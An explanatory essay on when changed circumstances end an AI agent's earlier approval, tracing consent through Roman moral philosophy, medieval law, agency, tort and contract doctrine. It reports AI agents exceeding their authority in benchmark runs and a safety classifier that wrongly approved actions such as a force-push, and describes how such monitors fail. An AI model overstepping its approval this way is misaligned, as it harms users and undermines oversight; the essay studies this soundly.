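# Changed circumstances and consent: when an AI agent should stop relying on an earlier approval

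## What it means for an approval to stop covering an action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, sending, editing or deleting, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Principals usually approve actions some time before the agent takes them, and circumstances can change in between. If they change enough, the approval lapses, meaning that it no longer covers the action even though nobody has withdrawn it. Moral philosophers in ancient Rome were already debating how much change is enough, and lawyers took up the question in the Middle Ages.

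Suppose that on Monday a user tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a conference. The user has seen a fare of $420 and sets no price limit or deadline. The agent is ready to buy on Friday. By then the fare may have gone up, the organisers may have moved the conference online, or nothing may have changed except the date. Does Monday's instruction still cover the purchase?

### What an approval does

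An approval is a principal's consent to an action or a class of actions by the agent. Such consent releases someone from a duty, as the philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent*. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* gives the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. By agreeing, you waive your right that the traveller leave the car alone, which ends the traveller's corresponding duty. Taking the car might still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and your family badly needs the car that week.

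Like the loan of the car, Monday's instruction removes only one objection to the purchase, that the agent would be spending the user's money without permission. It doesn't show that the purchase is a good idea. But unlike the loan, the instruction is also a request, so an agent that holds back is failing to do what the user asked.

Dougherty lists several open questions about consent, including what determines which actions a person permits. The scope of an approval is the set of actions it permits under given conditions. Some approvals cover a long period. For example, "Book my flights to all of this year's conferences" is a standing approval, meant to cover future actions without the agent asking again. Circumstances have many more chances to change during that period than they do before a single booking.

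### Out of scope, withdrawn or lapsed

Suppose the agent pays on Friday and the user complains, "I never asked for that," because the agent booked a hotel along with the flight. The complaint can be fair even if nothing has changed since Monday, because the hotel was out of scope then too. This is overreach, which means acting outside what the principal (here, the user) approved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules on people who act for others, gives an agent a duty to act only within the scope of its actual authority. Actual authority is the power to act for a principal that the agent reasonably believes the principal wants it to have.

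An approval also stops covering an action when the user withdraws it. Under the Restatement, a principal can ordinarily do this at any time, even after agreeing not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. This holds even if the agent predicts that the principal will come round. Dougherty describes a friend, Alfred, who books an appointment to have his ear pierced and changes his mind that morning. Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and regains it later, so the piercer knows he will afterwards say the piercing would have been fine, but he has still said no. With AI agents, the problem is more often that the revocation doesn't get through. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the discussions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, and one of their worries is that a revocation may not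 reach every agent in a chain. A second agent that was handed part of the job by the first may carry on as if the consent still held.

The remaining complaint is "You should have known I wouldn't want it any more." The agent bought exactly the ticket the user described, and the user never called off the purchase, but on Wednesday the organisers moved the conference online. Both sides had taken for granted that it would take place in Lisbon, and the arrangement depended on that, so it was a basic assumption of the instruction. The move online was a material change, meaning one that could reasonably alter the principal's decision to approve. Not every material change ends an approval, though, and much of the disagreement between the bodies of rules below is about which ones do.

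Lapse is the hardest of these to judge because nobody has said no. An agent can check for overreach by comparing the action with the principal's words, and for withdrawal by looking for a message. To judge a lapse, it has only facts about the world and the principal's silence, which could have several explanations. The user may not have heard what happened to the conference, may have heard and want a few days in Lisbon anyway, or may have assumed that any sensible assistant would cancel.

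If an agent treated every change as ending its approval, it would never book the flight, because fares change constantly. Asking about everything doesn't work either. Jenkins and colleagues point to cookie banners, which taught people to click through consent requests without reading them, and they leave open where to set the threshold for asking. The opposite failure is to keep using an old permission after it has stopped applying. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) calls this "residual authority" and shows that it can leave agents open to exploitation.

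Lapse is worth distinguishing from scope because mistakes about them have different causes. An agent that understands Monday's instruction perfectly can still go wrong on Friday if it doesn't check what has happened since. One can also treat lapse as a matter of scope, by reading Monday's instruction as "book the flight if the conference is going ahead in Lisbon", so that Friday's purchase was never in scope. This is logically sound, and the medieval lawyers discussed below built their doctrine this way.

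### Three bodies of rules

Contract law, agency law and the rules on medical and research consent all deal with what happens to an agreement when circumstances change, but their rules differ because they protect different things. None of them was written for AI systems. The Restatement, for instance, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both assent to it, and it is doubtful that software can assent. The rules are still useful here as models for how an AI agent should behave, whatever their legal force turns out to be.

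Contract law protects the bargain because each side makes plans that depend on the other's performance. Zimmermann (1990), in *The Law of Obligations*, adds that the whole community has an interest in legal certainty, which a court has to weigh against one party's wish to get out. The excuses are therefore narrow. Frustration of purpose, for example, excuses a party only when an event destroys the point of the bargain. In the Lisbon case, the airline has sold nothing and is relying on nothing until the agent pays. After that, there is a contract with the airline, and the usual reasons for strictness apply to it.

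The law of agency protects the principal's control over what others do in the principal's name. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and "subject to the principal's control." The Restatement also defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants when the agent acts. An agent that acts on Monday and again on Friday therefore needs a reasonable belief each time, and changed circumstances alone can end its authority.

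Medical consent protects a person's say over their own body and care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, over the twentieth century, it replaced an ethos of "doctor knows best" with one that put patients in charge. Such consent is limited in time. A patient who agrees to a procedure has not agreed to have it repeated forever, and a volunteer in one study has not joined the next, as *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out in an argument about personal data. This is the reason for re-consent, which means giving a person new information and asking them to approve again. Answering again takes a few minutes of a patient's time, which is a small loss compared with what they may lose if nobody asks. That favours asking again in medicine, but it isn't obvious that the same reasoning applies to an approval to buy a plane ticket.

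### The sword and the snowstorm

The idea behind these rules predates all of them. In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero imagines a man who leaves his sword with you while he is sane and asks for it back after he has gone mad. Ordinarily you must return what someone has left in your care, but here "it would be criminal to restore it to him". Cicero says you also should not return money to a man who deposited it and then proposes to make war on his own country.

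The two cases rest on different reasons. The owner of the sword has lost the capacity to make the request, whereas the owner of the money knows what he is doing and the objection is to the harm he will do. Neither quite matches the Lisbon case, in which the user is sane and harmless and hasn't said anything. Cicero comes closer when he says a promise doesn't bind if keeping it would be bad for the person it was made to. His example is the sun-god, who promised his son Phaethon anything he wished and let him drive the chariot of the sun, and Phaethon was killed by lightning. Cicero thinks it would have been better to break the promise. An agent that followed this rule would be free to overrule its principal whenever it thought it knew better, which agency law and medical consent exist to prevent.

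In *On Benefits*, written about a century later, Seneca emphasizes changed circumstances rather than harm. If you want to hold me to my word, he writes, "all the circumstances must remain the same as they were when I promised". He holds that every promise carries an unstated reservation: "If I can, if I ought, if things remain so-and-so."

This rule is unworkable if read literally, because some circumstance has always changed. Seneca says that any chance event leaves him free to revise his decision, but his examples are much more careful. He will go out to dinner as promised in cold weather, but not in a snowstorm. He will go to a betrothal before he has digested his meal, but not with a fever. He will stand bail for a friend, but not for an uncertain amount. In each pair something has turned out worse than he would have liked, but only the second version releases him.

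Seneca also considers what keeping the promise would cost and whether it could be undone. The philosopher Zeno had promised to lent a man 500 denarii, then found out that the man was unsuitable, and made the loan against his friends' advice. Seneca defends him because a loan, unlike a gift, can be called in, and because the sum was small. He adds that even Zeno would not have lent a larger sum. These considerations are a better guide for an agent than the maxim. For example, approval to buy a refundable ticket can survive more change than approval to buy a non-refundable one.

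Seneca does not separate a change in the world from a change in what the promisor knows. His main case is a man who turns out to be ungrateful, and presumably was all along, but Seneca calls the discovery itself a great change. An agent will meet both kinds. A fare that rises on Wednesday is new, while a baggage charge that the agent only finds at the checkout may have been there on Monday.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied Seneca's rule to a different question, whether someone who breaks a promise has lied. In *Lying*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, he answers that they have not if the situation has changed, since for a promise to bind "it is required that everything remain unchanged". The promisor meant what he said and took the appropriate conditions for granted, so he did not lie when he made the promise or break faith when he didn't keep it. Aquinas's example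 is Saint Paul, who said he would return to Corinth but met obstacles.

Aquinas uses Cicero's sword again in another question of the same work, *Epieikeia*, named after the Greek word for fairness. He argues that lawmakers write for what happens in most cases, and that in the rare case where following the letter of a rule would defeat its purpose, a fair person follows the purpose. You may do this on your own judgment only when the case is obvious. If there is doubt, you may not depart from the letter until the ruler has decided. With the principal in the ruler's place, this is a rule about when an agent should ask.

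Lawyers turned this idea into a doctrine, whose history Zimmermann traces. The Roman jurists had nothing like it, but Saint Augustine repeated the story of the sword, and his text passed into the *Decretum*, Gratian's collection of church law. In the first half of the thirteenth century, Johannes Teutonicus wrote a note on the word *furens*, which refers to the raging man who wants his sword. He said that all promises contain an unspoken condition that things stay as they are. About a century later, Baldus made this a general rule, which Macino, in *The Will of the Testator and the Clausula "Rebus Sic Stantibus"*, translates as "every promise must be understood valid as long as things remain the same".

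An early use of the standard wording, *rebus sic stantibus* or "things standing thus", is in a legal opinion by Petrus de Ancharano on a case rather like an agent's. According to Macino, a woman named Azolina made a will in 1383 that left a fixed sum to a monastery and the rest to the poor, as her executors saw fit. She then became a nun there. By her death in 1403, the monastery had fallen into poverty and the abbess was the only executor still alive. The abbess had twenty-year-old instructions from someone she could no longer ask. Petrus held that the clause applied to wills as well as promises, so the testator's stated wishes could be corrected in light of later events.

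A doctrine this broad can dissolve any agreement, and Zimmermann counts it among the most dangerous exceptions to the principle that people must keep their contracts. Augustin Leyser, one of its later defenders, tried to limit it to cases where the old state of affairs was gone and the promisor would not have agreed had he foreseen the change. Nineteenth-century lawyers, who valued certainty, largely dropped the doctrine. It came back in Germany after the First World War, when courts had to decide what to do with long-term contracts that the war had disrupted. Zimmermann regards the English doctrine of frustration as its counterpart.

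### The order of the decision

An agent acting on Friday on Monday's instruction must first establish what the approval covered, because a change only matters in relation to something the principal had in mind. It then needs a test for how large a change must be, on which contract, agency and medical consent differ. It must apply that test to the changes it will meet, which are mostly a different price, a new risk or the passage of time. It also needs a way to detect changes, and once it detects one, it must choose between pausing, asking again and carrying on. In the reverse case, a change seems to give the agent more freedom than the principal did, or to remove the reason for an earlier refusal.

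## Working out what the approval covered

When the user gave the instruction on Monday to book a flight to Lisbon for the conference, they didn't mention luggage, stopovers, travel insurance or how to pay, and it isn't clear what the $420 fare meant. If it was a ceiling, a fare of $440 on Friday is outside the approval and the agent shouldn't book. If it was only the price on the screen at the time, $440 is probably fine.

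### How agency law reads an instruction

The American rule, in § 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, is that an agent has authority to take the actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and any actions necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. As with actual authority in general, this depends on the agent's reasonable understanding "when the agent determines how to act".

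The user's objective helps the agent interpret a request, but it doesn't authorise every action that might further it. If a user asks for a flight to a conference, the agent needs no separate permission to enter their passport number on the airline's form, because that is incidental to buying the ticket. It would need permission to book a hotel room, even though a room would also help the user attend, because someone who asks only for a flight may be staying with friends.

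Section 2.02 also explains which interpretations are reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, even if it is unusual. For example, a user might call a flight "non-stop" if the passengers stay on the plane, even when it lands in Madrid on the way. An agent that knows this may book the Madrid flight. Otherwise, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty. That duty rules out a permissible reading of the words if it mainly benefits the agent or, with an AI agent, the company that runs it. Under the official commentary, a reasonable agent should assume that it may not take actions with major legal consequences, such as pledging the principal's property as security, unless the principal has expressly said it may.

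In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, act as substitutes and do what is best for the beneficiary. But an agent has to work out what the principal would want at the time it decides how to act.

An agent deciding on Friday can therefore use things it has learned since Monday. Suppose that on Wednesday it reads an email in which the user tells a colleague that their department pays up to $500 for flights. The email is new to the agent, but it is evidence of what the user had in mind on Monday, so it is relevant to the approval's scope. News that the conference has moved online is relevant to whether the approval has lapsed, but it isn't evidence of what the user meant. An agent that confuses scope with lapse may ask "Is $500 your limit?"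 when it needed to ask "Do you still want to go?"

The authority can last even if the principal's wishes change. DeMott points out that consent given in advance goes on "lurking" and can bind the principal to a deal they would by then rather avoid. So if the user no longer likes the idea of Lisbon but has given no sign of it, the agent still has authority to book.

DeMott contrasts this with consent to disloyal conduct, which has much stricter legal requirements. The principal must consent to a specific act, or to a type of act they could reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the material facts. If the company behind an AI agent earned a commission from one airline, the instruction "book my flights" would not entitle the agent to favour that airline.

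### Operations that patients had not agreed to

In many surgery cases, courts have had to decide what the patient's permission covered. The best known is *Mohr v. Williams*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1905. Anna Mohr had consulted an ear specialist, Cornelius Williams, and agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, Williams examined her left ear properly for the first time. He found that the right ear was less diseased than he had thought and that the left was worse, so he operated on the left ear instead. Mohr's family doctor was in the room and didn't stop him.

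Mohr sued for assault and battery and said that her hearing had got worse. Williams argued that he had meant well and operated skilfully. The court held that this was no defence if she hadn't consented, and that consent to an operation on one ear did not cover the other. It accepted that a surgeon may go further in an emergency, but was not persuaded that this was one.

An AI agent could easily reason as Williams did. He knew his patient wanted her ears treated. When he learned something new, he judged that a different action would serve her purpose better and took it while she was unable to answer. He may have been right about the medicine, but Mohr had chosen a specific operation as well as a goal.

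The *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1979), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, turns such decisions into a general test. Under § 892A, consent is effective only if it is to the particular conduct or to "substantially the same conduct". If the person attached a condition, or limited the consent to a certain time or area, the consent is effective only within those limits. It doesn't protect someone for anything they do beyond it.

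The word "substantially" is needed because nobody describes an action completely before agreeing to it. A surgeon who makes a slightly longer cut than expected is still doing what the patient agreed to. But physical similarity is a poor guide to whether a difference is substantial. Operating on the left ear is almost the same procedure as operating on the right, and the court still treated them as different because a patient could reasonably care which ear the surgeon cut.

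A person's words can also make a small difference decisive. In *Duncan v. Scottsdale Medical Imaging* (2003), a patient had agreed to sedation for a scan, but only with morphine or Demerol. She said a nurse assured her that she was getting morphine and then injected fentanyl, a related drug. The Supreme Court of Arizona held that this could be battery. The patient had ruled out fentanyl, though another patient might not have cared which of the three drugs was used.

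Some courts have read consent more broadly. In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), a surgeon who was removing a patient's appendix found cysts on her ovary and punctured them. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that consent to an internal operation is general unless there is proof to the contrary, so a surgeon may treat other problems near the incision if sound medical judgment requires it. The court reasoned that surgeons often can't tell what they will find inside, and that the patient is unconscious when they find it. An AI agent's principal can usually answer a message, so there is less reason to read an approval this broadly.

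The tort test is stricter than the agency test because it starts from the conduct that the person agreed to, while § 2.02 lets the principal's objectives fill gaps in the instructions. Suppose the 9 a.m. flight to Lisbon is full and the agent finds one at 9.40 for the same price. Both tests probably allow the switch. But suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder of duplicate photos, and the agent finds more duplicates in another folder. Deleting them would serve the user's apparent objective of freeing up space, so an agent could use § 2.02 to justify it. Under § 892A, deleting them looks a lot like operating on the other ear, which the consent didn't cover. The stricter test seems better for actions that are hard to undo and that affect things people care about for personal reasons. For routine purchases, it would make the agent ask the user too many questions.

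### What the person meant and what the other person could know

These tests don't explain what makes a permission cover an action. Philosophers disagree about whether this depends on what the person giving consent intended, what they managed to communicate, or what evidence was available.

Suppose the user's message on Monday ends, "Put it on my card." The user has a personal card and a company card, and means the company one. The agent paid for the last ten flights with the personal card and uses it again. The user's inbox, which the agent could have checked but didn't, contains a message from the finance department agreeing to pay for this trip. Did the user's approval cover a payment with the personal card?

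If the user's intention fixes the scope of an approval, this approval did not cover what the agent did, because the user never meant to permit it. Larry Alexander, Heidi Hurd and Peter Westen defend a view of this kind in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), a reply to Tom Dougherty. They hold that consent is a state of mind, and that what the other person knew affects only how much to blame them. On this view the agent went beyond the approval, even if its mistake was understandable. The view is attractive because the money belongs to the user, so what happens to it should depend on the user's will. But people point to consent to justify what they did, and the agent can't point to a thought that the user kept private.

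If scope depends on successful communication, then the approval covered neither card, because the user was thinking of one and the agent understood the other. That result is sensible here, since the agent should have asked, but the same view has an awkward consequence in other cases. If the user had clearly written "company card" and the agent had misread it, the agent's carelessness would have left it without permission to use the card the user named.

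In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Dougherty defends an evidential view: consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about what someone else may do, and its scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Whether the payment was in scope depends on whether the finance message counts as evidence. If the agent should have looked for the message, the approval covered only the company card. If no such message had existed, ten earlier payments would have been good evidence that "my card" meant the personal one, and the payment would have been in scope even though the user never intended it.

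Much of this dispute is about who should bear the risk of a misunderstanding. If intention is decisive, the agent bears it whenever the user's words are ambiguous. Under the evidential view, some of it falls on the user, who could easily have written "company card".

An AI agent can't inspect the user's intentions and can only confirm its understanding by asking. The evidential view, which is close to § 2.02, is the one it can follow in practice. But that view becomes very demanding for an agent that can search years of email in seconds, because what an approval covers might depend on everything in the inbox. A human assistant would check a recent thread about the trip and stop there. It seems reasonable for an AI agent to search further when more is at stake, although looking through private messages may itself go beyond what the user approved.

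An approval's scope is harder to work out when it has conditions. The philosopher Karamvir Chadha discusses conditional permissions in *Conditional Consent* (2021). An agent needs to tell different kinds of condition apart. "Book any flight under $500" limits which flights the agent may buy, so it has to check each flight's price. "Book a flight if my manager agrees to the trip" permits no booking until the manager agrees, whatever the price.

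Unspoken conditions are the difficult ones. The user would not have approved the purchase on Monday if the conference had already been online. They might also have refused if a friend had offered them a spare ticket, or if they had known about a party at home that weekend. If an approval were conditional on everything that would have changed the principal's mind, almost any approval could turn out to be invalid.

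Dougherty came close to accepting this in an earlier article, *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argued that deceiving someone about any feature that is a deal-breaker for them undermines their consent to sex, even if most people would find the feature trivial. In *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), Emily Tilton and Jonathan Ichikawa argue instead that people do validly consent in such cases, and that the question is whether what happened is what they consented to. Conventions about meaning help settle this, so secretly removing a condom takes the act outside the agreement, but telling a white lie does not.

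Their approach is useful in the Lisbon case. The user asked for a flight "for the conference", so a conference in Lisbon was arguably part of what they approved. The instruction included nothing about parties or friends with spare tickets. An agent can apply this approach without guessing at everything that might have put the user off.

### Writing the scope down

An agent can avoid much of this interpretation by agreeing on the scope with the user before it starts. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on this to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should act like a consultant working for a client under a written scope of work.

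The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) requires a scope that both the assistant and the user understand. It should settle which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including how much time and money it may spend), and when it must pause for approval. The product's design can set the scope, for example through a coding tool's setting for applying changes automatically, or the assistant can negotiate it with the user.

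OpenAI's example of a negotiated scope is a business trip to London. The user gives the dates, asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The user doesn't mention a budget. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it proposes to do. It assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights, counts three hotel nights, and proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. Then it asks whether to go ahead.

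The assistant suggested the $4,000 limit. If the user agrees, both of them know about a limit that the original instruction lacked, and the philosophers' accounts would all lead to the same conclusion about a $4,500 itinerary. One message also replaces several separate questions. But a busy user may agree to $4,000 without thinking about it, which would give the assistant clear approval for an amount the user would never have proposed.

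OpenAI suggests keeping scopes in a semi-structured record, so that software can check and enforce them. Its sample record has these fields:

| Field | What it would hold for the Lisbon flight |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Flight search, the airline's booking page |
| latest_time | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| max_cost | $500 |
| tool_constraints | Pay with the company card only |
| additional_details | Free text, such as "aisle seat if possible" |

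Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope.

This record settles whether the agent can accept a fare of $440 and which card it should use. But if the conference moves online on Wednesday, the purchase still satisfies every field. Only a free-text entry such as "only if the conference is in person" could prevent it, and somebody would have to think of that on Monday. A record like this works well for limits that people can foresee, but most of the hard cases about lapse involve something they took for granted.

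OpenAI allows no exceptions to an agreed scope, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. Under that rule, Williams would have had to wake his patient. Any agents the assistant hands work to must keep to the same scope and respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because this encourages them to click automatically, as they do with cookie banners. This is how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully do so.

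OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version to be similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but notes some changes that affect scope. In 2025 nobody could override OpenAI's separate rule on controlling side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, but now a user can do so explicitly. The new version also warns against getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to someone else.

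Under the new version, the model may also consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time for thought, and may raise this with them. It must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. For example, an agent that is sure the user would want travel insurance can suggest it, but can't buy it based on that prediction.

### How well AI systems judge scope

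The best measurement so far of how often agents overreach comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions, turned them into tasks and added variations, for a total of 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but the agent overreaches if it posts there from the user's account.

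For each task, the researchers wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions were out of scope. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish without them. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), for a total of 6,864 runs.

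The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness at high effort, overreached in 10.5%, and the worst in 26.6%. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Agents also overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing the job was not a sign that an agent had respected its limits.

Zhang and colleagues claim more than their results show when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents were already known to have overreached, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so an agent that overreached in some other way would have passed.

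The agents' mistakes about scope can't be put down to attackers alone. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the researchers compared a malicious instruction planted in the agent's environment with ordinary pressure, which could come from the user's own wording, a file or a colleague's message. The agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with the malicious instruction. Higher stakes also did not make the agents clearly more careful. In another 91 pairs, the researchers varied whether the forbidden action would directly harm safety or privacy. The agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

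Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort level and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the overreach, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user was also ideal in that it always replied, never got tired of questions, and refused every out-of-scope proposal.

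Another way to prevent overreach is to have a second model check the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier built for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly because users were accepting 93% of permission requests anyway. The classifier checks risky actions before they happen and blocks those the user hasn't authorised. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than an order.

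Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous, but then accepted something the user had said as consent without checking whether it covered that action. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it relied on the user's approval of a similar, earlier action.

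The Minnesota court avoided this mistake in the case about Anna Mohr's ears. Anthropic tried to correct it by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm. Catching more overeager actions also meant blocking more harmless ones. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then a closer look at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of ordinary work. Adding the closer look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

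A checker's judgment also depends on what information it has. *Same Action, Different Justification* presents pairs of cases in which an agent takes the same action but has authority for it in only one. Judge models that saw only the tool, the target and the parameters scored near zero on whether the action fell within delegated authority. This is unsurprising, since those details were identical within each pair, just as a $440 payment to an airline looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. A checker therefore needs to see more than the action to determine whether it was within scope.

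Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps out malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. It would also keep out the organisers' email saying that the conference had moved online, if the agent had found it by searching the user's inbox. The classifier could confirm that Friday's purchase matched Monday's instruction, but it would have no information about the move.

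## Deciding how large a change must be

Suppose the agent itself finds the organisers' email on Friday morning, before it has bought the ticket. It must decide whether moving the conference online is a large enough change to end its approval. It could use a test from contract law or one from agency law, but the two can give opposite answers.

The test in contract law is frustration of purpose. It applies when both sides could still do what they promised, but an event has made the exchange pointless for one of them, usually the one paying. A seller whose obligations have become extremely burdensome has to rely on impracticability instead. Impracticability matters more when costs rise than when events are cancelled.

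### The coronation cases

The doctrine goes back to the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Krell v. Henry* (1903). In June 1902, a notice in the windows of Paul Krell's rooms on Pall Mall, in London, advertised a view of the processions for Edward VII's coronation. C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use the rooms during the daytime on June 26 and 27. He paid a £25 deposit, with the rest due on June 24. Early that morning, the public learned that the processions would not take place on those days because the King was seriously ill. Henry refused to pay the remaining £50, and Krell sued.

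The letters that made up the contract didn't mention the coronation. Krell's lawyers argued that he had sold the chance to look out of a window on two particular days, and that Henry had taken on the risk that there would be no procession. Otherwise, they said, anyone in Krell's position would have to insure customers against disappointment without being paid for it. Henry's lawyers argued that the price, equivalent to a rent of many thousands of pounds a year, made sense only if he was paying to see the procession.

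The court decided for Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams looked beyond the letters to the notice in the window and what the housekeeper had told Henry, and concluded that both sides had treated the processions as "the foundation of the contract". He said judges in future cases should ask what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented performance, and whether the parties could reasonably be said to have had such an event in mind.

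He contrasted Henry with a man who hires a cab to Epsom for the Derby, a famous horse race, at an inflated fare of £10. If the race can't be held, the man still has to pay. Any other cab would do as well, and he can still insist that the driver take him to Epsom, because his reason for going is none of the driver's business. But Henry had chosen Krell's rooms for their position on the route, and Krell had offered them for the same reason.

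The same three judges ruled against the customer in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to Spithead, where the King was due to review the navy, and on a cruise round the fleet. The King's illness stopped the review, but the ships were still there. Lord Justice Romer said the object of the trip concerned only Hutton, not the boat's owners. Lord Justice Stirling thought Hutton had to bear the risk of a less attractive trip because carrying the passengers was his venture.

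Oddly, Hutton's contract mentioned the naval review, while Henry's letters didn't mention the procession. So whether a contract states a purpose doesn't settle whether that purpose is its foundation. The judges cared more about whether the other side had, in effect, sold the event along with the room or the boat. Weiskopf (1996), in *Frustration of Contractual Purpose*, goes further and argues that Krell had agreed to supply rooms with a view of a procession and could no longer do so, whereas the steamboat company could still supply its boat. If he is right, even the most famous frustration case gives little help to buyers who have only lost their reason for buying.

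### What a party has to show

The American version of the doctrine is § 265 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). It ends a party's remaining duties if an event substantially frustrates that party's principal purpose, the party is not at fault, and a basic assumption of the contract was that the event would not happen. The party may still be bound if the contract's language or the circumstances indicate it. *Frustration, the MAC Clause, and COVID-19* (Schwartz, 2022) explains how much courts demand at each step.

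A purpose is principal only if the deal would make little sense without it and the other side could have seen that. It is not enough that the party would not have made the deal otherwise. Courts tend to describe purposes broadly, which makes them harder to frustrate. In *Swift Canadian Co. v. Banet* (1955), a company in Philadelphia had agreed to buy lamb pelts from a Canadian supplier before the US government blocked further imports. The company had expected to receive the pelts in Philadelphia, but the court made it pay because it took the company's purpose to be trading in pelts, which it could still do anywhere else in the world.

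Substantial frustration means that the deal has lost all or nearly all of its value. *20th Century Lites v. Goodman* (1944) is a rare example. The owner of a drive-in restaurant in Los Angeles had leased a neon sign for three years, and about a year later the government banned outdoor lighting at night as a wartime measure. The court released him because a neon sign that could be lit only during the day was worth almost nothing. During Prohibition, courts generally released tenants whose leases allowed them only to sell alcohol, but tenants who were also allowed to sell cigars still owed the rent.

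Many courts have said the event must also have been unforeseeable. Schwartz thinks this goes too far, because kings do fall ill and a person with enough imagination can foresee anything. He treats foreseeability as evidence of who took the risk. If a tenant rents a shop to sell liquor before getting a licence, both sides know the authorities might refuse. A tenant who signs without making the lease depend on the licence has probably accepted that risk. Romer similarly wondered whether Henry, in renting Krell's rooms, had taken on the risk that the processions would not happen, but he deferred to his colleagues' view of the facts.

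A party also can't rely on an event that it caused. The doctrine ends only duties that have not yet fallen due. Henry had until the end of June 24 to pay the balance, and the news came that morning. If the balance had been due a day earlier, Krell would have had a much stronger claim to it.

Judges have very rarely used the doctrine of frustration. Anderson (1953), in *Frustration of Contract*, searched for cases in which an American court of last resort had expressly followed it and found none. He pointed out that people commonly make contracts and then see their plans fail. An employer stops needing an employee, or a tenant can't use the premises as intended, and neither expects the law to undo the deal. More than forty years later, Weiskopf found that courts said they accepted frustration but almost never released a buyer because of it.

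### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 led to a wave of frustration claims, many of them from restaurants that did not want to pay rent for dining rooms they were not allowed to open. Schwartz reviewed the early decisions and knew of only one final judgment in favour of such a claim.

Caffé Nero, the winner, ran a café in Boston. Massachusetts banned eating and drinking inside restaurants from March 24, 2020, and the café closed and stopped paying rent. Its lease allowed it to use the space only for a café where customers could sit and linger. The court excused the rent until June 22, when indoor service resumed, but said the result might have been different if the lease had permitted other uses.

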